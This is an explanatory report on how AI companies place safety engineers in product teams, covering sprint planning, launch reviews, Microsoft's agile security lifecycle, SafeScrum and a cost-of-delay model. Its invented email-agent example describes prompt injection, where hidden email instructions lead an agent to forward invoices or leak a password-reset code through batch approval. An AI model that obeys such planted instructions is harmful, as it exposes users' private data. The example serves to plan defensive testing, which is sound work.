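# Safety engineers in AI product teams: sprint planning, release schedules and conflict with builders

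## What it means to embed safety engineers in a product team

An embedded safety engineer joins in the daily work and planning of a team that builds an AI model or product, so the team plans safety work alongside features. A safety engineer is a technical employee whose main job is to find, measure or reduce harm from an AI system, whether from misuse, unintended behavior or security failures. Builders are the engineers, researchers and product managers whose main job is to deliver a model or a feature. The usual alternative to embedding is central review, in which a separate safety team assesses the work at set points, mostly before release.

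A safety engineer can sit with a product team every day and still report to a head of safety, because embedding doesn't determine who manages them. Much of the disagreement about embedding is about this reporting line, the chain of managers who set the engineer's priorities, pay and promotion.

"Embedded" originally referred to a company's own employees, but it is now also used for outsiders who scrutinise the company. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors" at the company, to give the public a clearer view of how it evaluates and manages risk, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can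 read the company's internal messages.

### What safety engineers and builders do all day

Job listings give the most concrete descriptions. Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Safeguards* is for someone to build systems that monitor how customers use its models, detect abuse, and pass the patterns to research teams, who can then harden the models in training. The engineer in OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Safety Engineering* would build internal tools that colleagues use to label data and review failure cases, especially those involving mental health. Some safety staff work even further from product features. The team in OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* creates training environments and data for agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy) and turns real-world failures into training signals. Security has its own specialists. An Anthropic listing includes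 design reviews and threat modelling (working out in advance how an attacker might get in) under "shift left", the software industry's phrase for doing security work earlier in development.

Safety in AI models is not always easy to separate from quality. Felipe Tiengo Ferreira, a technical lead on safety for Google's Gemini models, found the line fairly easy to draw when he worked on search ranking. In the Google podcast episode *The One with Parker Barnes, Felipe Tiengo Ferreira, and AI*, he asks whether a model that flatters its users has a safety problem or a quality problem, and concludes that anyone who works on safety ends up working on everything. If he is right, a company will struggle to hand safety to a separate department at the end of development, because so much of it depends on builders' decisions about quality.

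GitLab's *AI Section Product Development Flow* is an unusually detailed public account of how builders work. GitLab sells software development tools and is not a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable models), but its AI teams follow a recognisable pattern. A product manager owns the problem and the success criteria, an engineering manager owns the delivery date and the technical architecture, and a designer owns the experience. None of the three is responsible for safety. A working prototype must pass a security review, among other checks, before it ships, and reviewers have three days to consider decisions with legal or compliance consequences. The specialists therefore review work that the trio has already shaped. Embedding one of them in the team would involve them in those earlier decisions.

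### Sprints, standups, backlogs and launch reviews

Many software teams plan in short cycles and take their vocabulary from Scrum, a method that Ken Schwaber and Jeff Sutherland developed in the 1990s. Its official rules are in the Scrum Guides (2020). A sprint is a fixed period of a month or less, often two weeks, in which a team of about ten people or fewer completes work it chose in advance. The team chooses from the backlog, an ordered list of everything it might do to improve the product. One person, the Product Owner, decides the order. A safety engineer who wants a new test near the top has to persuade the Product Owner, as does anyone else who wants the order changed, such as a salesperson who wants a particular feature.

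During the sprint, the team holds a standup, a daily meeting that Scrum limits to 15 minutes, to report progress and obstacles and adjust the plan. Work counts as finished only when it meets the definition of done, a written set of conditions for every item. The team may not release an item that falls short and must return it to the backlog. If the whole organisation has a definition of done, every team must treat it as a minimum. A company could therefore require all its teams to pass a safety test by adding it to that definition, without having to persuade each Product Owner.

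In practice, teams adapt the standard sprint routine. GitLab's AI teams work in monthly milestones and have no daily standup. They meet for 30 minutes once a week, hold a monthly kickoff and a monthly retrospective, and do the rest in writing. An embedded safety engineer on such a team would need to follow the written record closely, because relying on meetings alone would leave them without updates for several days at a time.

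Scrum has no launch review, the process that determines whether a company may release a model or feature, and AI companies add their own. Sprints do end with a review meeting, but under Scrum's rules, teams should never treat it as a gate, and they may ship before the sprint is over. OpenAI's *Program Manager, Safety* describes a job that involves tracking risk tables, mitigations, monitoring plans and decision points for each launch, from early scoping until after the release. Anthropic's *Technical Program Manager, Safeguards* describes someone who makes sure that the safety classifiers (automated filters that flag harmful requests or answers) work on every platform, coordinates a "war room" on launch day and drives the go/no-go calls. That person also has to balance the filters' robustness against the delay they add and the number of innocent requests they flag. OpenAI's *Preparedness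 Framework*, of April 2025, adds another layer for the most serious risks. A group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the top leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

### Models run on a different calendar

A team can often write, test and ship a small product feature within one sprint. Changing what a model does may take anywhere from minutes to weeks, depending on where the safety engineer intervenes, and Ferreira gives rough figures for Gemini. The crudest fix is to block the exact wording of a harmful request. Engineers can deploy this very quickly, but it fails as soon as somebody rephrases the request. Google has also developed methods that train narrow slices of the model, with a couple of hours for training and another couple for deployment. A small extra round of post-training, the stage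 that adjusts a model's behaviour after it has learned from its main body of data, takes weeks, mostly because people have to design the steps and create the data sets.

Two weeks is ample time to block the phrase and probably enough for the narrow retraining. It may not be enough for the round of post-training, let alone for training a new model. A safety engineer who sits only with a product team can therefore adjust filters and instructions easily, but will have difficulty changing the underlying model unless they can also get work onto the training team's schedule.

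OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company can now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It has built automated evaluations to keep pace, while experts continue slower "deep dives" to check that the automated tests measure the right things. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, reports a wider move in late 2026 towards in-house evaluations throughout development, instead of reliance on a final assessment. Models can also pose risks at other stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different protections for each: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while employees use the model, and defences against misuse at scale once customers have it.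 Product sprints belong mostly to external deployment, when the model has already been running inside the company.

Ferreira says his own organisation, Google, used to have one team for fixing the current model's problems and a separate team for long-term safety research. Over about two years the teams came to work side by side, because researchers who once had two years to develop an idea now have a few months before it has to be ready for the next model. The release schedule thus led to a kind of embedding. This worries Ferreira because it leaves too little time for the long-term work.

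### Five arrangements

Most ways of combining safety staff and product teams are mixtures of the five in the table, which describes how each would normally work. A particular company may well divide decision-making powers differently, and companies seldom publish who can overrule whom below top leadership.

| Arrangement | Who sets the person's priorities | When the person first sees the work | Who can overrule them |
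|---|---|---|---|
| Central review | The head of the safety team | At set checkpoints, often when a model or feature is close to release | Company leadership |
| Embedded, safety reporting line | A safety manager, who negotiates with the product team | During planning | The product lead on the order of the backlog; company leadership on release, if the safety manager escalates |
| Embedded, product reporting line | The product or engineering manager | During planning | The same manager |
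| Safety champion | Their usual product manager, who allows some time for safety | While designing or building it | Their usual manager, though a central safety team may advise or escalate |
| Temporary rotation | The manager of the host team, for a fixed period | During planning if the host is a product team; at its checkpoints if the host is a central safety team | The host manager during the rotation; the home manager usually keeps a say over pay and promotion |

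OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is the clearest published example of central review, but the organisation around it has changed since the company wrote its framework, so the framework alone is a poor guide to who now assesses risks. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, citing the Financial Times, says that in summer 2026 the company broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and gave areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in separate teams.

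OpenAI's job listings show two reporting lines for safety engineers. The Safety Engineering team is in Safety Systems, the company's safety department. The team in *Software Engineer, API Safety* is under "Core Product & Platform", in the group that runs the interface through which outside developers use OpenAI's models. Both teams build safeguards and work with researchers. The API post calls for someone comfortable weighing risk against speed, reliability and convenience for developers. If the org chart works as the heading suggests, that person's manager has to weigh the same things and also has a product to ship. The listings don't show whether either engineer attends a product team's standup, or who prevails when they object. Some safety teams cut across departments. Google's *Senior Staff Technical Program Manager for Safety and Privacy, GeminiApp, DeepMind* is a listing for the leader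 of a "virtual team" that designs safety measures directly with the people building the models.

A safety champion is a builder who takes on part-time responsibility for safety within their own team, an idea that comes from software security. *The factory gate fallacy*, an essay on managing AI risk, points out that people outside security teams make thousands of relevant decisions, and no company will hire a specialist for each one. Champions can cover more of these decisions than specialists alone, but they still have a full-time job building things. Rotation moves a builder into safety work, or a safety engineer into a product team, for a limited time. Both sides learn from this, but a person who will soon return to their old manager may be reluctant to antagonize that manager.

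### Closeness and independence

A safety engineer inside the product team learns of a risky design while it is still easy to change, and has the standing with colleagues to get it changed. But the engineer also comes to share the team's deadlines and friendships, and perhaps its boss, which makes it harder to insist that a release wait. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* recounts both arguments being made when OpenAI placed its safety teams under a research executive in July 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wanted safety to have an "earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions", while critics replied that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay a product. Moving safety staff away from the builders helps only if the people they report to are willing to back an objection. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI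 safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that when Google decided to move a responsibility team of about 90 people from its DeepMind laboratory to the department that handles lobbying and public policy, employees feared the team would be less independent and less able to spot risks in new models.

### What kinds of evidence exist

No one appears to have published an account of how a frontier lab's safety engineers work in standups and sprint planning, or a controlled comparison of AI teams with and without an embedded safety engineer. The case for or against embedding therefore has to rely on less direct evidence.

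The labs' own documents are good evidence of formal structure, but they record intentions. Anthropic's *Product Manager, Safeguards*, for instance, lists working out how to build in "safety by design upstream" as part of the job, and Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a team involved at every stage from training to enforcement. Neither shows how often builders changed their plans as a result.

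Staff accounts are closer to daily practice. Ferreira and his colleague Parker Barnes, a product manager, are frank about the pressure to ship quickly, though they were speaking as current employees on their employer's podcast. People who resign can speak more freely, but they are also the most likely to be unhappy. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's major launches, wrote on leaving that as far as he knew he had never met a colleague there with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes him at length, along with a reply from Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who called the core of the criticism substantial and correct. Agreement from someone still at the company makes the criticism more credible, but it is about whom OpenAI hires and bears only indirectly on which teams those people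 should work in. Press reports cover reorganisations and internal memos, often second-hand. The Next Web relies on Wired for the OpenAI story, and Engadget relies on the Financial Times.

The remaining evidence comes from other fields. Software security is the closest, because its specialists also began by reviewing products late in development and then tried to get involved earlier, and because AI labs employ such specialists themselves. But engineers can usually agree on what counts as a security hole, whereas much of AI safety is a matter of judgement, as Ferreira's flattering model shows. Studies of ethics staff at technology companies cover such disagreements more directly but contain less about engineering. Aviation has long given safety staff real authority, under outside regulators and on certification schedules far slower than any in the AI industry.

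## How safety work is planned inside a sprint

The example in this section is a team of seven, including one safety engineer, that works in two-week sprints. The team is adding an agent to an AI assistant. The agent can read the user's email and send replies. The team and its figures are invented, but the planning methods are real. Those methods, and the evidence on how well they work, come from software security, industrial safety and software ethics, not from AI labs.

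The most obvious danger is prompt injection. Anybody can send the user an email, and the agent will read it. An attacker can include instructions in the message, for example to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address, and the model may follow them as if the user had typed them.

### Refining the backlog

A few days before a sprint begins, the team goes through the items near the top of the backlog, splits the large ones and estimates how long each will take. If the product manager brings an item called "answer routine email", the safety engineer brings a short threat model that lists what the agent can reach, who might want to misuse it and the worst message it could send. The team decides which of these dangers need work in the coming sprint and records each as a backlog item, linked to the feature, with a test that will show when the work is finished.

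It is hard to tell when a vague safety requirement has been met. *An Exploratory Study on Applying a Scrum Development Process for Safety-Critical Systems* (Wang, Ramadani and Wagner, 2017) followed 14 students at the University of Stuttgart who spent a year building smart-home devices, partly under a version of Scrum with added safety analysis. The students had several ways to check whether a feature worked, but no clear criteria for whether they had met a safety requirement. The researchers' remedy was to write the criteria in a "Given-When-Then" format. For the email agent, a criterion might read, "Given a message with a hidden instruction to forward invoices, when the user asks for a summary, then the agent sends nothing." A builder can turn that into an automated test, but could hardly do the same with "the agent should resist manipulation".

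Refinement usually fails because the safety part comes too late. In Stuttgart, the students and their safety expert at first settled the safety requirements in the sprint planning meeting, and sometimes had to start designing and testing features without them. For three-week sprints, the researchers added a separate meeting a week before planning. This helps, but one student pointed out that it is hard to set safety requirements for features the team has not yet chosen. The email team has the same problem if the product manager has not decided whether the agent should open attachments. The best the safety engineer can do is probably to draft a rough threat model of the likely features and correct it at planning.

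### Planning the sprint

Seven people working for ten days give 70 person-days. Meetings, code reviews, support requests and illness use up some of this, so the team counts on 75% of it, or 52.5 person-days. The builders propose 52 person-days of feature work. The safety engineer asks for 15 person-days for four tasks and another 5 to fix any problems found in testing.

| Work | Person-days | Outcome of planning |
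|---|---|---|
| Search and summarise the inbox | 12 | In the sprint |
| Draft replies | 8 | In the sprint |
| Send replies | 6 | In the sprint |
| Set-up screens for new users | 6 | In the sprint |
| Prompt injection tests | 5 | In the sprint |
| Confirmation step before sending | 4 | In the sprint |
| Logging of what the agent does | 3 | In the sprint |
| Evaluation run on the finished build | 3 | In the sprint |
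| Held for repairs | 5 | In the sprint |
| Read attachments | 8 | Postponed |
| Send at a scheduled time | 6 | Postponed |
| Send to groups of contacts | 6 | Postponed |

The safety work and the reserve take 20 days, or 38% of the usable time, so three features have to wait. The product manager will dislike the delay, but postponing attachments and group sending also makes the first version safer. Attachments are another place to hide malicious instructions, and group sending would spread the damage from a single bad message. Some of the safety work is only delayed, because the agent will need new injection tests when it can open attachments.

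An estimate in person-days also doesn't show who will do the work. The safety engineer has only 7.5 usable days in the sprint, so a plan can't assign them all 15 days of safety work. Their time is enough for the injection tests and most of the evaluation run. Builders must do the other half, including the confirmation step, the logging and most of the repairs.

The sprint backlog is the record of the meeting, with an owner for each task, and it should list the three postponed features and why they were postponed. Planning fails when the team agrees to the safety tasks without removing other work. It would then have 72 days of work and only 52.5 days available, and would probably drop the tasks that no customer will notice. Some of the Stuttgart developers thought features were more important than safety requirements, and Wang and colleagues attribute part of the resulting conflict to having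 nobody available to settle safety questions in time.

### Standups during the sprint

At a standup, the safety engineer reports which tests have failed and which need a builder's help, but what the others say may be more useful. Suppose that on day four a builder mentions that she has changed the confirmation step so users can approve several replies at once, because early users found it tiresome to approve each one. An alert safety engineer will ask what the user sees before approving, and the team can decide on the spot to add a test for batches, recording it as one more line on the task board.

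If the safety engineer is absent, nobody asks about safety. A Stuttgart developer complained that the safety expert did not work in the same room as the team and kept different hours. To fix this, the researchers split the job between an internal safety expert, who was a member of the development team, and an external expert, who dealt with the other stakeholders. The two met every week. After the change, the developers' ratings of the project's technical design fell slightly. The researchers thought this was because joint design work now depended heavily on one person, the internal expert.

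EPLAN, a German software company, uses a lighter process. A Scrum Master and a Product Owner there told Wang and colleagues that they hold a technical meeting before each planning session. The Product Owner invites experts to it based on the sprint's goals, and those experts may then join the daily standups. One interviewee liked the idea of having specialists inside the team but worried about their training, responsibilities and personal development. Inviting experts by topic would work for the email agent as long as the Product Owner recognises that batch approval is a safety topic.

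### A fault on day nine

Nobody asked about batch approval, and the fault shows up in the evaluation run at the end of day nine. The agent follows an instruction in a test message to copy a password-reset code from another email into its reply. The confirmation screen lists that reply as one of six without showing its text, so a hurried user would approve them all.

The repair needs 4 person-days. The team has 5 in reserve but can use only 1.5 of them on the repair, because only two people know the code for the confirmation step and they have 1.5 usable days between them on day ten. The remaining 2.5 person-days of work move to the next sprint and last until its second day. The safety engineer then has to repeat the evaluation, which takes 3 person-days, or four working days for one person at 75%. Sending will therefore be ready around day six of the next sprint.

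If the team had run its first evaluation on day six, even on an unfinished build, the same two people would have had 6 usable days left, enough to make the repair and repeat at least the failed tests before the sprint ended. The size of the reserve matters less than when the team learns what it has to repair, so the team also needs to calculate the cost of delay separately.

On day ten the team can release the agent with sending switched off, provided that reading and drafting have passed their own tests. It can also hold back the whole agent, or ask for an exception, which means releasing with a known fault. The decision is much easier if the team agreed before the dispute which failures would block a release. The team must not mark the item as finished and open a new one called "improve confirmation screen", because people at the next planning meeting will then see the fault as a minor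 improvement competing with attachments.

### Sprint review and retrospective

In the sprint review, the team shows its work to the people who asked for it. The safety engineer brings the evaluation results, including the failures, and the team and the Product Owner decide which items are finished and which return to the backlog. They should record the model version they tested with each result, since a new model may behave differently on the same messages. A review fails when the team only demonstrates the agent answering friendly emails, because everything works and the visitors leave believing the product is ready.

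In the retrospective, the team discusses how it worked during the sprint. The safety engineer asks why a change to a safety feature reached the build on day four without a test. The team might decide to run the first evaluation by day six in future sprints and to require the safety engineer to review any change to the confirmation step. It records each decision with an owner. When retrospectives fail, it is mostly afterwards, because nobody sets aside time for the improvements in the next sprint and feature work displaces them again.

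### Microsoft's method: sorting tasks by frequency

The email team chose its safety tasks from scratch, which is slow and can lead to an argument every fortnight. Microsoft already had a list of security tasks, the Security Development Lifecycle, but had designed it for very large products such as Windows, with releases years apart. In a talk to security specialists, Coblentz (2010) listed the difficulties for agile teams: they could not complete every activity in each sprint, their threat models soon went out of date, and they had no security specialists.

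Microsoft's *Security Development Lifecycle for Agile Development* (2009) solves this by sorting the tasks into three categories.

- Every-sprint requirements are so important that a team may not release anything without them. They include running code analysis tools, updating the threat model for new features, and making sure that team members have had security training in the past year. If more than 20% of the members have not, the sprint fails.
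- Bucket requirements recur but can wait. There are three buckets, for verification, design review and response planning. A team must do at least one task from each bucket in every sprint and may choose which, but no task may go undone for more than six months.
- One-time requirements come with a deadline. A team has one month to name its security expert, three months for its first full threat model, and a year to move to the latest compiler.

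At the end of every sprint, a security adviser checks that the team has met these rules and has no serious security bugs open. Teams can apply for exceptions, and longer exceptions need more senior approval. For a moderately severe requirement, the team's own security champion might be able to approve a two-week exception alone, while a six-month one might go to senior management. This seems sensible for a product with a long life, but on a team that releases every two weeks, it lets somebody inside the team waive a requirement for an entire release.

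The agile version of Microsoft's security requirements keeps everything on the original list. Bryan Sullivan of Microsoft said in Visual Studio Magazine's *Q&A* (2009) that removing anything would have made it less secure than the original. But Microsoft admits that teams can temporarily skip some requirements, and that a product may even be released without the team ever having completed some of them. The company also did not require a sprint devoted entirely to security, because it did not want security work to slow feature delivery significantly.

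The categories transfer quite well to the email agent. Injection tests and an updated threat model belong in every sprint, a privacy review can go in a bucket, and naming the person who responds to incidents is a one-time task. The six-month limit is a poor fit because a lab may replace the underlying model several times in that period, and an attack's failure in March is weak evidence about the model in use in August. An AI team would do better to treat the relevant bucket tasks as due again whenever the model changes.

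Microsoft's worked example contrasts with the fault on day nine. An imaginary team with a four-week sprint selects ten features and adds its security tasks. At the start, two members read up on threat modeling, build the threat model and discover that attackers might be able to read users' personal data. The team adds two urgent tasks and returns four of the ten features to the backlog. It finishes the required security work by day nineteen and releases on time. The fault was serious, but the team found it before most of the features existed, so it could make time for the repair by building fewer of them.

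Microsoft reports no trial of the agile method. According to the company's own figure, the original Lifecycle cut vulnerabilities in shipped software by more than half, but teams using that process could not postpone tasks from one release to the next.

### SafeScrum: analysis outside, feedback inside

Microsoft tried to fit all the security work into sprints, whereas *The application of Safe Scrum to IEC 61508 certifiable software* (Stålhane, Myklebust and Hanssen, 2012) leaves some safety work outside them. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that people's safety depends on, such as fire alarms. The researchers checked whether a Scrum team could meet each of 372 requirements and sub-points in the standard's software part, then designed a variant of Scrum to deal with the difficulties.

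In SafeScrum, specialists analyse the risks of the whole system before the sprints begin. They put their conclusions in a safety backlog, which is separate from the feature backlog but cross-referenced to show which features affect which safety requirements. The team draws on both backlogs in each sprint. At the end of the sprint, it validates the safety of what it has built so far, and the results can change the high-level plans and the next sprint's priorities. An independent safety validator may take part in this check and should attend the retrospective.

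For the email agent, the outside analysis would cover what happens when the same assistant also has access to the user's calendar, files and bank. The email team cannot work that out in two weeks and may not know what the other teams are building. The benefit of the two backlogs is less certain. Stålhane and colleagues justified them by observing that safety requirements are quite stable while features change often. But attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate language models, so an AI team's safety backlog may change as fast as its feature backlog. The cross-references would still be useful, because somebody might have noticed the problem on day four if there had been one between batch approval and the confirmation requirement.

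*Quality Assurance in Scrum Applied to Safety Critical Software* (Hanssen, Haugset and colleagues, 2016) describes the industrial trial at Autronica, a Norwegian maker of fire and gas detection systems. A team of five developers began work on fire detection software in January 2014, in four-week sprints. Scrum assumes that a team looks after quality by itself, but after a few months this was no longer working. The Scrum Master was spending more and more time checking compliance with the standard, and documentation and test coverage had become unsatisfactory.

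The researchers and the team created a quality role within the team, to be close to the work and the information. Traditionally, the company would have given the job to a quality department outside the project. Mostly at the end of each sprint, the person in the role checks whether new code is too complex, whether the documentation is complete, whether tests cover the code, and whether each requirement can be traced to the code that implements it. They verify that colleagues have met these criteria but do not do the work for them. They may close minor issues alone so that the whole team can spend its meetings on the difficult ones.

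This study is some of the closest evidence on embedding a specialist in a Scrum team, and it supports the idea that self-organising teams need one when safety demands are high. It is weaker evidence on results, because the researchers helped design the process they studied, there was no comparison team, and the product was still years from certification. Autronica also had an outside assessor who would eventually inspect the records, which gave everyone a reason to keep them. SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute where several of the researchers worked, later extended the approach to all the safety phases, having learned that agile thinking should be part of a project from the start.

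The Stuttgart project used a variant of SafeScrum in which the team also analysed hazards during each sprint. In the first sprint with the new analysis, the team identified 6 software hazards and dealt with 3. In the next, it identified 10 and dealt with 6. The developers rated most aspects of agility slightly lower than under ordinary Scrum, and the timing of planning much lower. Wang and colleagues concluded that safety had generally improved after the changes to meetings and roles, but the first sprint under the new arrangement produced fewer safety requirements than the last one under the old. This was probably because the internal expert was still learning and the team ran the analysis once instead of twice. The counts are weak evidence about which arrangement is safer, because the comparison covers only two sprints of each and the product was growing. The students' complaints about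 lateness and absence are more useful, partly because the EPLAN interviewees recognised the problem of late requirements in their own projects.

### Methods from software ethics

Threat models start from an attacker, but an email agent can also harm people when there is no attacker, such as those who write to the user in confidence and don't know that a machine reads their emails. An ethical user story adds such a person's needs to the backlog in the same form as a customer's request: "As somebody who writes to a user of this agent, I want to know when a machine has written the reply." The team can then estimate, rank and test the story like any other backlog item.

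Someone still has to think of a user story before the team can plan it. ECCOLA, a method for AI developers, uses a deck of cards that each present an ethical issue. The team picks the cards it considers relevant to the coming iteration. The cards take little effort to use and fit easily into refinement, but teams choose them based on what they already think matters. A team that has never thought about the people who write to its users may well not pick the card that covers them.

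Zuber, Kacianka and colleagues propose a more structured process, called EDAP, in *Ethische Deliberation für agile Softwareprozesse*. The team identifies the ethically relevant aspects of a decision, weighs the conflicting values, and builds the result into the software. It documents its reasoning clearly enough for outsiders to check. For batch approval, the email team would have to write down that it was weighing the user's convenience against control over what goes out in the user's name, and explain its choice. Somebody reading that note might well have asked what the confirmation screen showed.

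Zuber's group thinks agile development suits this kind of deliberation because the team talks constantly and always has a working product in front of it. A discussion about a real confirmation screen is easier to finish than one about autonomy in general. But according to *Ethics in agile software development (EDAP)*, a summary by bidt, the Bavarian institute that ran the project until the end of 2025, goodwill among developers is not enough, and companies must also provide time, clear responsibility and suitable processes. The summary lists a framework, academic papers and a textbook among the results, but no trial showing that teams made better decisions with the process than without it.

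Others are less sure that sprints are a good place for ethics. *How Can Human Values Be Addressed in Agile Methods?* (2021), a case study of a popular framework for large agile organisations, found opportunities to address human values in documents, roles, practices, meetings and culture, but did not settle whether agile principles might get in the way. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) argues that agile teams give developers more standing to raise concerns and meetings in which to raise them, but that more meetings will not help if nobody on the team has the concepts to recognise a problem. Working in small increments can make this worse over time. For example, each step from summarising email to sending it in batches looks like a modest extension of the last, so nobody has to ask whether the user still knows what is being sent in their name.

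### Safety work that fits sprints badly

Red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, has no natural end. The team allotted five days to the injection tests in the plan, but a sixth day might reveal more attacks that succeed. Microsoft offers a partial solution in the "spike", a side project with a clear goal and a fixed length. During a spike, the team looks for security bugs and judges how bad they are, leaving most repairs for later. If it finds many in sensitive code, it schedules another spike. This limits the time spent searching, but finding nothing in three days does not prove that the agent is safe. Microsoft advises that if a program never crashes at the start of fuzz testing, which bombards it with malformed input, the test is probably inadequate and the team should find out why. The team should be equally suspicious if red teaming finds no weaknesses in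 a new email agent.

Research is even harder to plan. The best defence against prompt injection might be to train the model to distinguish the user's instructions from text it happens to read, but no one can say how many sprints that will take or whether it will work. A safety engineer who makes up estimates will keep missing deadlines. The team can instead fund a two-week attempt and then decide whether to continue, without promising a result or making the release depend on one. In the meantime, the team has to rely on the confirmation step.

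Risks that cross several teams have no obvious backlog. If the email agent can read a calendar invitation that another team's agent wrote, an attacker might plant an instruction in one product and have it carried out in the other, even if each team passes all its own tests. SafeScrum's outside analysis is the best of these methods for handling such risks, provided that somebody has the authority to put the resulting tasks into both teams' sprints. Otherwise each Product Owner will have good reasons to think the other team should make the repair.

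### When teams measure promises

GitLab's planning rules show how the ordinary goal of predictability can work against safety tasks of this kind. Before each monthly milestone, engineering commits to what it will ship, and the product manager agrees to protect that scope. The company then tracks "say/do", the ratio of what a team promised to what it shipped. Teams document ad hoc requests and scope changes so that everyone can see how a change of direction affected the work.

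Suppose the email team worked under such a measure and had promised ten items. On day nine it finds the fault, moves people from other work to repair it, and ships eight. It scores 80%, since the repair wasn't promised and doesn't count. A team that never ran the evaluation would have shipped all ten and scored 100%. This is an inference from the rules, not a finding about how the teams behave, and nobody at GitLab has described it as a problem. But a safety engineer who keeps finding faults in the second week would lower the score, and colleagues might start to hope for fewer discoveries.

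Two other GitLab rules reduce the pressure. The most severe bugs have their own deadlines, whatever else is in the plan, so a safety fault rated severe enough would get attention. This gives people a reason to dispute the rating, so the team should agree in advance how to rate a successful injection attack. GitLab also reserves 15% of each milestone for design improvements and another 15% for engineering maintenance, so that neither backlog grows unnoticed, but it sets no share for safety. For the email team, 15% of usable time would be just under 8 person-days, which would cover about half of the planned safety tasks and leave no time for repairs. That share might sustain the safety work on a settled product, but a new agent that can send email would need more.

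The simplest correction is to count the safety work, including the evaluation run and the five days for repairs, among the team's commitments, so that a team that uses that time has delivered what it said it would. The log of ad hoc requests could also help. If it shows three late safety requests in three months, all about changes to the confirmation step, the team has a good argument for involving the safety engineer before anybody changes that code.

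## Whether earlier involvement saves time and finds more problems

An earlier evaluation would have given the email team time to repair its confirmation screen within the sprint. But the example is invented, so it can't show how often earlier involvement helps or whether a safety engineer should always start as early as possible.

People who recommend early involvement usually promise that the team will find problems sooner and find more of them, and that the product will do less harm after release. A company can get one of these benefits without the others. If a safety engineer finds on day two what a final reviewer would have found on day ten, the team saves time but customers receive the same product. If the engineer finds a problem the reviewer would have missed, fixing it makes the product safer but probably delays the release. A team might also find many more problems without preventing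 any harm, if the extra problems are trivial or nobody fixes them.

### A simple model of the delay

Suppose that a finished feature goes to a separate safety team for a final review, which takes r days. There is a probability p that the feature has a serious fault. If it does, the builders spend w days on rework and the reviewers then repeat the whole review. The expected delay between finishing the feature and releasing it is

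r + p(w + r)

Now suppose that a safety engineer works with the team from the start. The extra meetings and tests delay the feature by e days. The engineer catches a share s of the faults, and the builders fix each of these in f days. The feature still has to go through the final review. Compared with final review alone, the team saves

ps(w + r − f) − e

The expression in brackets is the time the team saves on each fault the engineer catches, which is the time for the avoided rework and second review minus the f days spent on the early fix.

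Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the final review takes 5 days, half of all features have a fault, and a fault found at that review adds 8 days of rework and a second 5-day review. With final review alone, the expected delay is 5 + 0.5 × 13 = 11.5 days. Suppose also that involving the safety engineer early takes 1 day per feature and catches 70% of faults, each of which then takes 2 days to fix. Each fault caught early saves 13 − 2 = 11 days, so early involvement saves an average of 0.5 × 0.7 × 11 − 1 = 2.85 days per feature and reduces the expected delay to 8.65 days. Early involvement saves time if the engineer catches more than about 18% of faults.

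The wait varies widely around these averages. With final review alone, the team is equally likely to wait 5 days or 18. With the engineer, it waits 6 days if there was no fault (50% of the time), 8 if the engineer caught it (35%) and 19 if the engineer missed it (15%). For the half of features with no fault, the builders wait a day longer and see no benefit. But the risk of waiting more than 15 working days falls from 50% to 15%, which may matter more than the average to a company that has announced a launch date.

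The result depends heavily on the numbers, as the table shows. Each row changes only the values given in the first column.

| Change to the example | Delay with final review alone (days) | Delay with early involvement (days) | Share of faults the engineer must catch to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 11.5 | 8.65 | 18% |
| Only one feature in ten has a fault (p = 0.1) | 6.3 | 6.53 | 91% |
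| Late repairs are as quick as early ones (w = 2) | 8.5 | 7.75 | 40% |
| Late repairs require four weeks of retraining (w = 20) | 17.5 | 10.45 | 9% |
| The review takes one day and late repairs take two (r = 1, w = 2) | 2.5 | 3.15 | Cannot break even |

Early involvement saves time even if late repairs are as quick as early ones, because the team avoids a second five-day review. If the company could cut the final review from five days to one, the original delay would fall from 11.5 days to 5.5 without embedding a safety engineer in the team, provided the shorter review found as many problems. Where a review takes a day and the repair is easy, the team might as well finish the feature and see whether it passes.

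The model assumes that a feature has at most one serious fault and that the repair always passes the second review. If the repair failed, the team would face another 13 days of rework and review, so early involvement would look better. The model also assumes that the engineer never raises a false alarm, which makes early involvement look better than it otherwise would. The variable e counts only days of delay, so it leaves out the engineer's pay. The company pays a full-time safety engineer for ten days in a two-week sprint, even if their presence delays the feature by only one day.

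The most misleading assumption is that the final reviewers find every fault. If they don't, an embedded engineer may find some that would otherwise have reached customers. If this happened with a fifth of features, the model would add 0.4 days of delay for the repairs and count no benefit from them, although they may be the engineer's most useful work that year. A company that judged its safety engineers only by the time they saved would encourage them to ignore these faults.

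A company can estimate most of the other quantities from its launch records, but s is difficult to estimate because nobody knows whether the reviewers would have caught a fault that the engineer has already removed. The company could have the reviewers test some early builds without seeing the engineer's findings, and then compare the results.

### The belief that late faults cost far more

A late repair in the example takes four times as long as an early one. Many software engineers would expect a much larger difference. The classic source is Barry Boehm's book *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), which has a curve showing the cost of a repair on large projects rising about a hundredfold before the software reaches the customer. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, searched for the evidence behind this belief and found that nearly every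 citation led back to Boehm's book or related work. A report on NASA projects listed nine "studies" of how the cost of errors grows, but four were made-up examples, one was a pen-and-paper exercise, and only Boehm's used real project data.

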